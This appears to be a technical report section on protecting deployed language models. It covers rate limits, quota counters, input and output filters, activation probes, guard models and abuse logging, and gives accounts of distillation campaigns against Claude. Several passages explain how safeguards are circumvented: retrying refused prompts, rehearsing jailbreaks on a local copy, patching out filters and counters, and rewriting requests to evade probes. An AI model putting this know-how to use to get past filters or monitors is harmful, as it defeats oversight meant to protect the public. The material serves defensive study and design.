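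The quality of a copy made with a given query budget Q depends on the model and on the choice of queries. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that a moderate number of queries was enough to copy simple models closely. Later researchers related the number of queries to the quality of the copy, and others used software to choose the most informative queries. A limit strict enough for one method can therefore be too loose for a better one. To separate the effect of the method from that of the budget, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests six copying methods with the same budget and then varies the budget for four of them.

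An attacker can also retry a request that the model has refused. Replies usually involve some random choice, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, and the attacker can reword the prompt between attempts. Repeated attempts make success more likely. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, one kind of attack on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

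Ordinary rate limits do little to slow down repeated attempts to get past a model's refusals. At 4,000 requests a minute, 200 attempts take three seconds. A provider that wants to slow down retries needs a second, much lower limit that counts only requests the model or a filter refuses. After ten refusals in an hour, for instance, the account would have to wait. But filters also refuse harmless requests, so this limit would also lock out legitimate users, such as nurses asking about overdoses.

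### Why a limit per account is not enough

The providers' limits apply to a whole organisation, project or account, so users can get a higher total allowance by creating more accounts, but not by creating more keys. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three distillation campaigns made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

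Under the small bucket in the earlier example, one account would need 185 days to make 16 million requests, but 24,000 accounts making about 670 requests each could finish in 11 minutes. The people running the real campaigns had no reason to hurry, and some accounts probably made far more requests than the average. But no sensible per-account limit would have stopped them, because an ordinary business can easily send 670 requests in an afternoon.

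Providers can make each additional account less useful. Anthropic may start new customers on limits below its standard ones and raise them as the account builds a history. Google requires $100 of spending and three days before a customer can move to its second paid tier, and $1,000 and 30 days for the third. These rules reduce B and r for new accounts and raise the price of a large N for anyone who needs high limits. They do little against a campaign that needs only a few requests from each account, since even at ten requests a minute, a new account can send 670 requests in a little over an hour.

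A provider could also give a group of accounts one shared bucket, for example all those that use the same payment card. The bound for the whole group would then be B + rT, however many accounts it contained. It is hard to identify related accounts without also restricting unrelated customers who share a network or a reseller, and a rate limiter cannot make that distinction.

### A copied model on one device

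A provider cannot apply account quotas or token-bucket limits to someone who runs the weights on their own hardware. The only limit is the speed of that hardware. At 30 tokens a second, a laptop takes about 17 seconds to produce a 500-token answer and can produce about 5,200 such answers a day. The owner can raise that number by buying a faster machine, copying the weights to a second one, or using software that processes several prompts at once.

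The laptop is slow by cloud standards. The Start tier's output limit would allow about 1.15 million answers of the same length in a day, more than the output of 200 such laptops, unless the account reached its spending cap first. The cloud is the better tool for spam or bulk translation. But an attacker retrying refused requests needs only hundreds of attempts, and the laptop can make 200 full-length attempts in under an hour. Nobody outside sees them, and they cost only electricity.

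A local copy of a model can also weaken limits in the cloud. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* recounts how Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute for an image classifier in 2017 and used it to make images that also fooled the original. An attacker can similarly test prompts on a local language model and send only the most promising ones to the cloud. A prompt that works on one model may fail on another, but failed attempts on the local copy don't count towards the cloud provider's limits.

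Limits remain useful at the edge when users share capacity. A hospital with an appliance can give each employee a token bucket in its gateway, so one person's batch job doesn't delay everyone else. The owner of an Ollama server can do the same for callers from other machines.

The provider's limits also still apply to any part of an app that uses the cloud. For that part, Google recommends Firebase App Check, which can use evidence from the phone to check that a request comes from the genuine app. The provider can then count requests by device, or issue anonymous one-time tokens to limit use without learning who sent each request.

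### AICore's quotas on Android

AICore, Android's system model service, has the most detailed limits of the edge deployments described so far. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, a guide to the interfaces apps use to access Gemini Nano, lists three restrictions.

AICore applies two quotas to each Android app. An app that makes too many requests in a short time receives the error `BUSY`, and Google suggests that it retry with exponential backoff. An app that exceeds its quota for a longer period, such as a day, receives `PER_APP_BATTERY_USE_QUOTA_EXCEEDED`. Google's reference page for these errors, *GenAiException.ErrorCode*, explains that AICore counts this second quota against the app's uid, the number Android uses to identify an installed app, and restricts the app to preserve the battery. Google's guide gives no figures for either quota, so developers have to handle the errors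 when they occur.

The third restriction is that only the app in the foreground can run the model. Any other app receives `BACKGROUND_USE_BLOCKED`, even if it is running a foreground service, the Android feature that lets a music player, for example, keep playing while the user does something else. Google notes that `BUSY` can also mean that an app made a request from the background, so an app that receives `BUSY` should check whether it is still in the foreground before it waits and tries again.

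A developer who persuades a user to install five apps gets five quotas, just as a customer with five accounts gets five rate limits. But under the foreground rule, an app can run the model only while the user is using it, so the user would have to open each app in turn. Chrome's Prompt API has no comparable protection, since TrendAI found no rate limit on it.

According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2026 talk by Google staff, AICore attributes battery use to the app that caused it. One speaker compared this with GPS, which people accept only in apps they find useful. The speaker imagined asking users whether to let an app use so much of its quota, but Android doesn't show such a prompt. In the summary, background requests wait in a queue behind the foreground app, but according to the documentation, AICore rejects them. Developers who use ML Kit should expect the rejection.

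AICore's limits restrain ordinary apps and protect the battery, but a device's owner can avoid them by installing an app that includes its own model and never contacts AICore.

### Counters that only increase

A company that sells a model for use on customers' machines may want a strict quota, for example because a customer has paid for 1,000 answers. The simplest method is to keep a counter in a file and refuse to run the model when it reaches 1,000. But the customer can reset the counter by editing the file, or by reinstalling the app, which deletes it. If the quota renews every day, the customer can also renew it early by setting the clock forward.

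Signing the file stops the owner from editing it, but the owner can still restore an old copy. For example, the owner can back up the disk when the counter is at 10, use the remaining 990 answers, and then restore the backup. The old file's signature is still valid because the app wrote that file. If the app runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole state can be saved and reloaded, the owner can do this in two clicks.

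Security chips in many computers can keep a counter that software can increase but never decrease. Restoring an old copy of the disk doesn't change the counter, so a customer can't use that method to reset a quota. Suppose the counter stands at 5,000 when the customer buys 1,000 answers. The company signs a licence that allows answers until the counter reaches 6,000. The licence names the chip, so the customer can't use it on two machines. Before each answer, the app increases the counter by one, reads the new value, and stops if it is above 6,000. When the customer buys another 1,000 answers, the company signs a new licence with a limit of 7,000.

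The app has to increase the counter before it gives the answer. Otherwise the owner could cut the power between the two steps and get an uncounted answer. The memory in these chips also tolerates only a limited number of writes. The app can reduce wear by adding one to the counter for every block of 100 answers, with the licence counted in blocks. At 5,200 answers a day, that means 52 writes instead of 5,200, and the customer loses at most the rest of one block in a crash.

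A counter measures only use, so it is better suited to enforcing a prepaid total than a token bucket, which refills over time. To refill the bucket, the app also needs either a clock that the owner cannot set or a signed statement of the time from a server. A machine without a network connection cannot reach the server, so it has to rely on the clock.

The counter also can't force the app to check it. An owner who can patch the app or has a readable copy of the weights can bypass the comparison with 6,000, just as they could bypass a filter. To enforce the limit against such an owner, the company has to encrypt the weights and have the hardware release the key only to unmodified software that checks the counter. That software must also keep the decrypted weights where the owner can't read them. Otherwise the owner can request one answer, copy the weights from memory while the app is producing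 it, and then run the model without the counter.

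## Filtering prompts and outputs

A caller who stays within every rate limit can still ask for something dangerous, so providers also check the content of each exchange. A filter runs a classifier on the text going into the model or coming out of it, and blocks the exchange if the score is too high. The filter backs up the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which someone with the weights can undo.

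### Input, output and exchange filters

An input filter scores the prompt before the model starts to answer. Blocking a prompt at this point saves the compute needed for a reply and prevents a harmful one. However, the filter has to predict from the prompt what the answer would contain. A question about how a poison works could lead to first-aid advice or to instructions for poisoning someone.

An output filter scores the answer itself. Most services show text as the model generates it, so the filter has to work on unfinished answers. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on monitoring models while they run, notes that text filters check streamed output in chunks. If a filter runs every 50 tokens, a user may read 49 tokens of a harmful answer before the next check. The service can prevent this by holding each chunk back until it passes, which adds about a second of delay at 50 tokens per second.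 Shorter chunks reduce the delay, but the filter has to run more often.

An exchange classifier scores the answer together with its prompt because the meaning of some answers depends on the prompt. "Yes, take both at once" could refer to two suitcases or two medicines, and a filter that scores only the answer can't distinguish between them.

### False positives and false negatives

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges it lets through. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the filter blocks an exchange. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

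Harmful requests are rare, so even a filter with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful and a filter catches 90 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also blocks about 10,000 harmless prompts, so over 99% of the blocked prompts are harmless. With a rate of 0.05%, it blocks about 500 harmless prompts, which still make up 85% of the blocked prompts. A cloud provider with millions of users therefore needs a false-positive rate far below 1%.

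### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show how far a cloud provider can reduce errors and the computing that filtering requires. The company trains them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. The system it described in 2025 had separate input and output filters, refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased the computing needed to run the service by 23%.

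In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with a single exchange classifier, then reduced the computation it needed in two steps. They paid testers to look for ways past each version. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
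|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier (production system) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of serious weaknesses but used 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to evaluate the answers. The researchers built a cascade to reduce this. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm from the first classifier only adds some computation, so the operator can set that classifier's threshold low.

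The first classifier checks every exchange, using about a third as much compute as the second, and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the average across all traffic is 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units per exchange. The first classifier accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of that total, so making the second more efficient would save little. The best way to reduce compute further is to replace the first classifier.

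In the production system, a probe that reads the model's internal state first checks each exchange, using almost no compute, and passes on about 5.5% of them. Average compute falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.433, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The production system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

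Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, compared with about one in 260 for the system described in 2025. The new design doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the version of the older design that the researchers tested for comparison refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

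Testers attacked the production system about 198,000 times in an estimated 1,736 hours of work and found one serious weakness. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. At the rate found for the earlier cascade, the same number of attempts would have found fewer than two serious weaknesses, so finding one is weak evidence of better protection. The results are stronger evidence that the large saving did not noticeably weaken the system. The tests covered only questions about these weapons, so they don't show how well the same design would work against fraud or cyberattacks.

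### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers represent what the model has computed about the text so far, and a linear probe uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training determines W and b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of −7 gives about 0.1%.

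The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters (weights) needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work while the model is still answering is harder. The researchers labelled whole exchanges, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag even the harmless beginning of an exchange that later turns harmful. To avoid this, they gave each position in the text a training weight proportional to e^z, where z is the probe's sum, averaged over the last 16 tokens. A position with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3, so training concentrates on the passages that look harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily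 penalises confident false alarms. Averaging also prevents one odd token from triggering the filter.

On recorded attacks, the probe performed better than the small classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the larger one, but it also flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. For exchanges that the probe passes on, the production system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's.

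### Google's probes for Gemini

Google also uses probes in its live Gemini service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with ordinary Gemini models instructed to act as classifiers, testing them on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Some of the results follow.

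| Classifier | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.50% | 11.37% | 55.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The simple probe failed on very long prompts because it averages its score over the whole text. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so it can be trained using only short prompts. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

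Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears exchanges that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. The error rate weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

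The probes remained vulnerable to determined attackers. When another model rewrote harmful requests to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Good average accuracy on known attacks therefore does not show that a filter will stop someone who keeps trying.

### Apple's guardrails

Apple's Foundation Models framework lets apps use a model of about 3 billion parameters that is built into Apple's operating systems. According to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), the framework's filters, which Apple calls guardrails, check inputs and outputs. The inputs include the user's prompt, the developer's instructions and the model's calls to tools. If a filter blocks something, the app receives an error and has to decide what to show the user. Apple leaves developers to handle risks specific to their apps. A recipe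 app, for example, might need to warn about allergens.

The security company CyCraft tested the framework in June 2025 on the first beta of macOS 26. CyCraft's *A First Look* reports an average safety score of 99.5% over 2,280 prompts designed to get past safety rules, the highest of the models it compared. The filter blocked most of these prompts before the model answered. In a separate test, software repeatedly reworded 50 harmful requests based on the model's replies. CyCraft judged that 13 of the final prompts produced technical detail that could help an attacker. The high score therefore applies mainly to prompts that attackers have already published.

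CyCraft's score also doesn't measure how often the filter blocks harmless requests, because every blocked prompt counted as a success. Developers have reported such cases. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the developer of a snooker app reports that the iOS 27 test version refused "Tell me about Judd Trump", a request about a professional snooker player.

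Apple offers a permissive mode that relaxes the filter. This solved the problem when the app asked for ordinary text, but it had no effect on guided generation, in which the model fills in a fixed structure such as a player's name, nationality and date of birth. The developer needed this structure to display the answer as a player card. As one workaround, the developer considered having the model return only the player's ID number and letting the app fill in the name, but this may not be enough because the user's question would still contain the name.

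### Phi Silica's content filter

Microsoft lets app developers adjust the content filter for Phi Silica, its small model for Windows. The filter covers four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Developers can set a separate limit for each category, and different limits for prompts and responses. An app for children could use strict limits throughout, while an app for crime writers might allow more violence.

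According to Microsoft, the filter's default setting is "medium", which allows content at severity levels 0 to 3. The "low" setting allows only levels 0 and 1. The documentation also lists a "high" setting, but it is unavailable because the filter blocks content at level 3 and above. The documentation lists level 3 as both allowed and blocked, so developers who depend on that boundary should test it.

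Phi Silica's content filter uses the same four categories as Microsoft's cloud filter, Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft says the Phi Silica filter behaves the same whether the model runs on a dedicated AI chip or a graphics processor. It also warns that the filter reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of attacks on the model. None of the categories is specifically for fraud or cyberattacks, so an app that has to block them needs an additional check.

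### Small guard models

A developer who bundles a model in an app also has to supply the filter. One option is a guard model, a classifier that runs beside the main model. The widely used open guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and can take seconds per request on an ordinary processor, so researchers have built smaller ones.

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard with 15 million parameters, trained to decide whether a model should answer a prompt. On the paper's own test data, the guard was right 97.75% of the time. It took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones, including a Samsung S21 from 2021. The guard checks only prompts, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked safe.

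da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained several small guards to imitate Llama Guard 3, an open guard from Meta. They tested them on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, many of which they chose because they looked harmful. Some guards have to judge actions as well as text. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, built one for agents, models that operate a phone's apps for the user. It looks at the screen and the agent's proposed action, such as confirming a payment, and can block the action before it takes effect.

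| Guard | Parameters | Hardware | Median delay | Harmless cases blocked | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT guard | 66 million | Desktop processor | 24 ms | 10.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 guard | 0.5 billion | Desktop processor | 128 ms | 3.8% | 29.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, for comparison | 8 billion | Not timed | Not timed | 4.8% | 26.4% |
| MobileGrail, 4-bit version | 2 billion | Phone chip | 4.7 s | 14.3% | 19.0% |

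MobileGrail's percentages come from a different test, in which a harmless case is a whole task and a harmful case is a single action, so they can't be compared with the others. The Qwen2.5 guard's delay was measured on a compressed version, and its error rates on the uncompressed one. Compression made that guard slightly worse at identifying the type of harm.

These results suggest that a small guard doesn't necessarily miss many more harmful prompts than a large one. The guard with 66 million parameters caught more harmful prompts than the one with 8 billion, but it also blocked twice as many harmless ones. The large guard missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute part of the problem to their category definitions, since guards of every size did badly on harmful advice. LiteLMGuard's figures are much better, but its test was easier because the test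 data came from the same collection as its training data.

Delay depends heavily on how much text a guard writes. DistilBERT produces only scores, in a single pass, whereas MobileGrail writes a short explanation and a record of what the user has authorised. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter guard, which does not write out its reasoning for routine decisions, takes 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a guard that does.

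Averages can also hide slow cases. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that converts a prompt into a list of numbers and applies a simple classifier. It typically takes about 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of requests take at least 326. Where timing affects safety, developers have to plan for the slow cases. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes a system designed for roadside computers that communicate with vehicles. The system has a limit of 150 milliseconds, and its checks finish within 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

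Many published guards have been timed only on data-centre hardware. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that the smallest version of its guard runs in 8 milliseconds and uses 1 gigabyte of memory, but on an NVIDIA H100, a processor far more powerful than anything in a phone.

### The memory cost of a guard

The memory for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by 8. At 4 bits per weight, a 3-billion-parameter model needs 1.5 gigabytes, and a 1-billion-parameter guard adds 0.5 gigabytes, or a third more. A guard the size of LiteLMGuard needs only 60 megabytes, even at 32 bits per weight.

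A guard model needs more memory than its weights take up, because the software also needs working memory for images, text and intermediate results. The weights of MobileGrail's 2-billion-parameter version should take about 1 gigabyte at 4 bits, but Zhang and colleagues measured a peak of 3.67 gibibytes (about 3.9 gigabytes). Going from 8 bits to 4 reduced the peak by only 0.12 gibibytes, so the weights were not the main factor. A version built on a different 1.6-billion-parameter model peaked at 1.10 gibibytes but took 5.6 seconds. Developers therefore need to measure a guard on the phones they plan to support.

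A cascade can run a large guard on only 5% of exchanges, but it doesn't solve the memory problem. The device must either keep the guard in memory or load it from storage when an exchange needs a closer look, and loading it delays that exchange.

### Probes on devices

A probe needs almost no extra memory. The linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, which take up about 22 kilobytes at 32 bits each. In a preliminary comparison, it scored 86.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9. However, the probe read the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model, which is too large for a phone.

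Ready-made probes are now available for many open models. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes for 29 of them. The probes check the prompt and the answer as it is generated, and add less than 0.5% overhead to running the model. A developer who bundles one of these models could use its probe instead of a guard.

The main obstacle to adding a probe is lack of access to the activations in the model's layers. *Undercurrent* points out that common server software gives extensions only the model's final scores for the next token. An app that calls a system model, such as Apple's or Phi Silica, receives even less, just the finished text, so only Apple or Microsoft could add a probe.

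A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Device makers compress models for different chips and adapt them to particular tasks, and either change can alter the activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that researchers usually test probes on the same model version they were trained on. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) concerns thresholds, since one chosen for one version may not suit the next. A separate guard reads text, so it can stay the same when the main model changes.

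Probes are therefore the better choice for a company that controls both the model and the software that runs it, as long as the company retests the probe on every version it ships. An app developer who uses someone else's model service needs a text-based guard. Probes and text-based guards also work well together because they tend to miss different things, according to Anthropic's results.

### When the filter is missing

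A local filter can fail because its file is damaged or hasn't finished downloading. The software must then either fail open, which means running the model without the filter, or fail closed, which means not running the model.

Apple's framework fails closed, blocking prompts when a safety file is missing. In the Apple developer forum thread *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, a developer asked the model to find the time in "Go to gym at 7PM". The framework refused with a message that the prompt might be unsafe, but the error details showed that the real cause was a missing safety file. Apple called this a bug and suggested opening the settings page for its AI features to restart the download. Another developer's error listed a missing model called `instruct_300m.safety`, which suggests that the filter includes a separate model with about 300 million parameters.

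Failing closed is safer, because otherwise anyone able to delete the file could switch off the filter. However, a failed download can then disable every feature that uses the model. The error message should also distinguish a missing filter from a blocked prompt. In this case, the misleading message could have led the developer to look for a problem in a harmless sentence.

### Filters in the owner's hands

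Failing closed doesn't stop an owner who can change the software, because the code that refuses is part of that software. Nakka and colleagues' test app could turn LiteLMGuard on or off so that they could compare the results. A normal app has no such switch, but an owner who can modify its code can add one, or run the weights without the filter.

Even an owner who leaves the filter in place can study it. With a readable copy, the owner can see the score for any prompt and find the threshold, without needing an account that a provider could suspend. A prompt that gets past the filter on one phone will probably get past it on every other phone with the same filter, until the maker updates it. A company should also avoid shipping the classifier that protects its cloud service, since attackers could practise on the copy.

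A local filter is much more useful when the owner wants it. A parent or employer may want to limit what other people can do with a device, and most users don't want a deceptive message to make their phone's agent send money to a stranger. Zhang and colleagues tested the MobileGrail guard against this kind of deception in 110 tasks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because the agent could continue after the guard blocked a harmful step. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because that count includes attacks the guard interrupted.

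## Centralised logging and abuse detection

A filter scores one exchange at a time, so it can't detect misuse that is visible only across many exchanges. A cloud provider can look for this kind of misuse because every customer's requests pass through its gateway, which can log them.

### What a provider can record

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Account | Who the customer claims to be, and how old the account is |
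| Time | Whether requests follow a working day or a program's schedule |
| Network address | The caller's approximate location, and which other accounts use the same connection |
| Payment details | Which accounts pay with the same card |
| Prompt and answer | What the caller asked for and received |
| Tool calls | Which commands or searches the model tried to run |
| Filter scores | How close an exchange came to being blocked |

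OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API that may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Payment details are usually stored in a separate billing system, and the account number links them to the logs.

Tool calls are the most important part of an agent's logs. A prompt such as "check these servers" is ambiguous, but the commands that follow usually show whether the agent is installing updates or looking for a way to break in.

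### From the log to a ban

The provider's software first compares each account's use with its past use and with that of similar customers. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring how much an account uses relative to its subscription. They also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, and for volumes typical of a large enterprise. The software then groups accounts that share a payment card, a network address or an unusual prompt.

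Next, a reviewer reads a sample of the flagged exchanges and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a university whose students all share one network address. If the reviewer finds none, the provider can demand proof of identity, block the requests or ban the accounts. Anthropic tries to trace linked accounts to one organisation instead of banning them individually, so that it can act against the whole operation, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report on eight months of investigations.

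As a last step, providers sometimes report the abuse they detect to outside parties. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material. In most other cases, they decide whether to tell the authorities or warn their competitors.

### How a harmless request becomes evidence

Anthropic has published an approximation of a prompt it saw in a distillation campaign. The prompt instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, with its full reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but according to Anthropic, variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

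Repetition alone is weak evidence of abuse, because an ordinary app sends the same instructions with every request. It becomes suspicious when the requests are spread over hundreds of accounts in different names, because an honest developer can send them all from one account and has no reason to conceal their common source.

Bayes' rule shows how weak signals add up. An investigator starts with the odds that a group of accounts belongs to a campaign, then multiplies them by a factor for each signal:

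odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is how many times more common that signal is in campaigns than among ordinary customers. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 10,000. The accounts have different names but share a card (L₁ = 100), send variants of one prompt (L₂ = 50), and start and stop together (L₃ = 20). The three factors multiply to 100,000, so the odds become 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

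The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent. If the same piece of software produces both the similar prompts and the similar timing, the timing adds little evidence. Leaving it out reduces the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%, which would justify a closer look but not a ban.

### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic named three Chinese laboratories as the organisers of the distillation campaigns mentioned earlier, which involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

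| Laboratory | Exchanges | Skills it wanted | Evidence Anthropic cited for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
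| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

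DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at about 1% of the total. Some of its prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out reasoning that could have led there, which produced step-by-step training examples. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A laboratory can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly graded behaviour more likely. The accounts worked in sync and shared payment methods, which suggested to Anthropic that someone was distributing the load among them.

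Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the connection between them harder to see. It later concentrated on reconstructing Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Some legitimate apps also switch to the newest model automatically, so a quick switch by one customer means little, but a simultaneous switch by many supposedly unrelated accounts is much better evidence that one organisation controls them.

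Anthropic also compared network addresses to attribute the campaigns, and in some cases other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed the attribution. Anthropic responded with classifiers that detect distillation, including attempts to extract reasoning, and tools that find coordinated accounts. It shared technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. Finally, it began working on ways to make replies less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

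This account is Anthropic's own. The company competes with the laboratories it accused, and it used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The day after the disclosure, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) noted that none of the three had issued a statement countering the claims. Google had disclosed a similar problem weeks earlier. According to The Hacker News, Google had disrupted attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts. Google's disclosure makes it more credible that such campaigns happen, but doesn't confirm who ran the ones against Claude.

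### Larger campaigns that are harder to recognise

In a letter dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report gave much higher figures and extended the accusations to seven laboratories.

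| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. It added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. An instruction repeated at that volume is relatively easy to find. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

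Moonshot's newer method left a less obvious pattern. According to Anthropic, the company secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Real people had written the prompts for their own purposes, so the prompts lacked the repetitive structure of the earlier campaigns. To detect this method, a provider has to rely on signs of the proxy network, such as accounts that share addresses or payment methods.

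SenseTime, another of the seven, bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. A laboratory that gets its data this way doesn't need to query Claude itself. The provider's log shows an ordinary user's conversation, because the copying takes place elsewhere.

Small projects are also hard to detect. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project in which university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. Eight accounts could have collected 5,000 answers at the average rate of the February campaigns.

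Anthropic has since made Claude's replies less useful to copy. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning. Altering the earlier messages that this reasoning depends on is a common way to expose it, and since Fable 5.1 new API accounts cannot do so. Accounts that appear to resell access or operate from unsupported countries may have to verify their identity. The US agencies go further and recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. If the detection is wrong, an innocent customer would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also warn that the laboratories test replies for such countermeasures.

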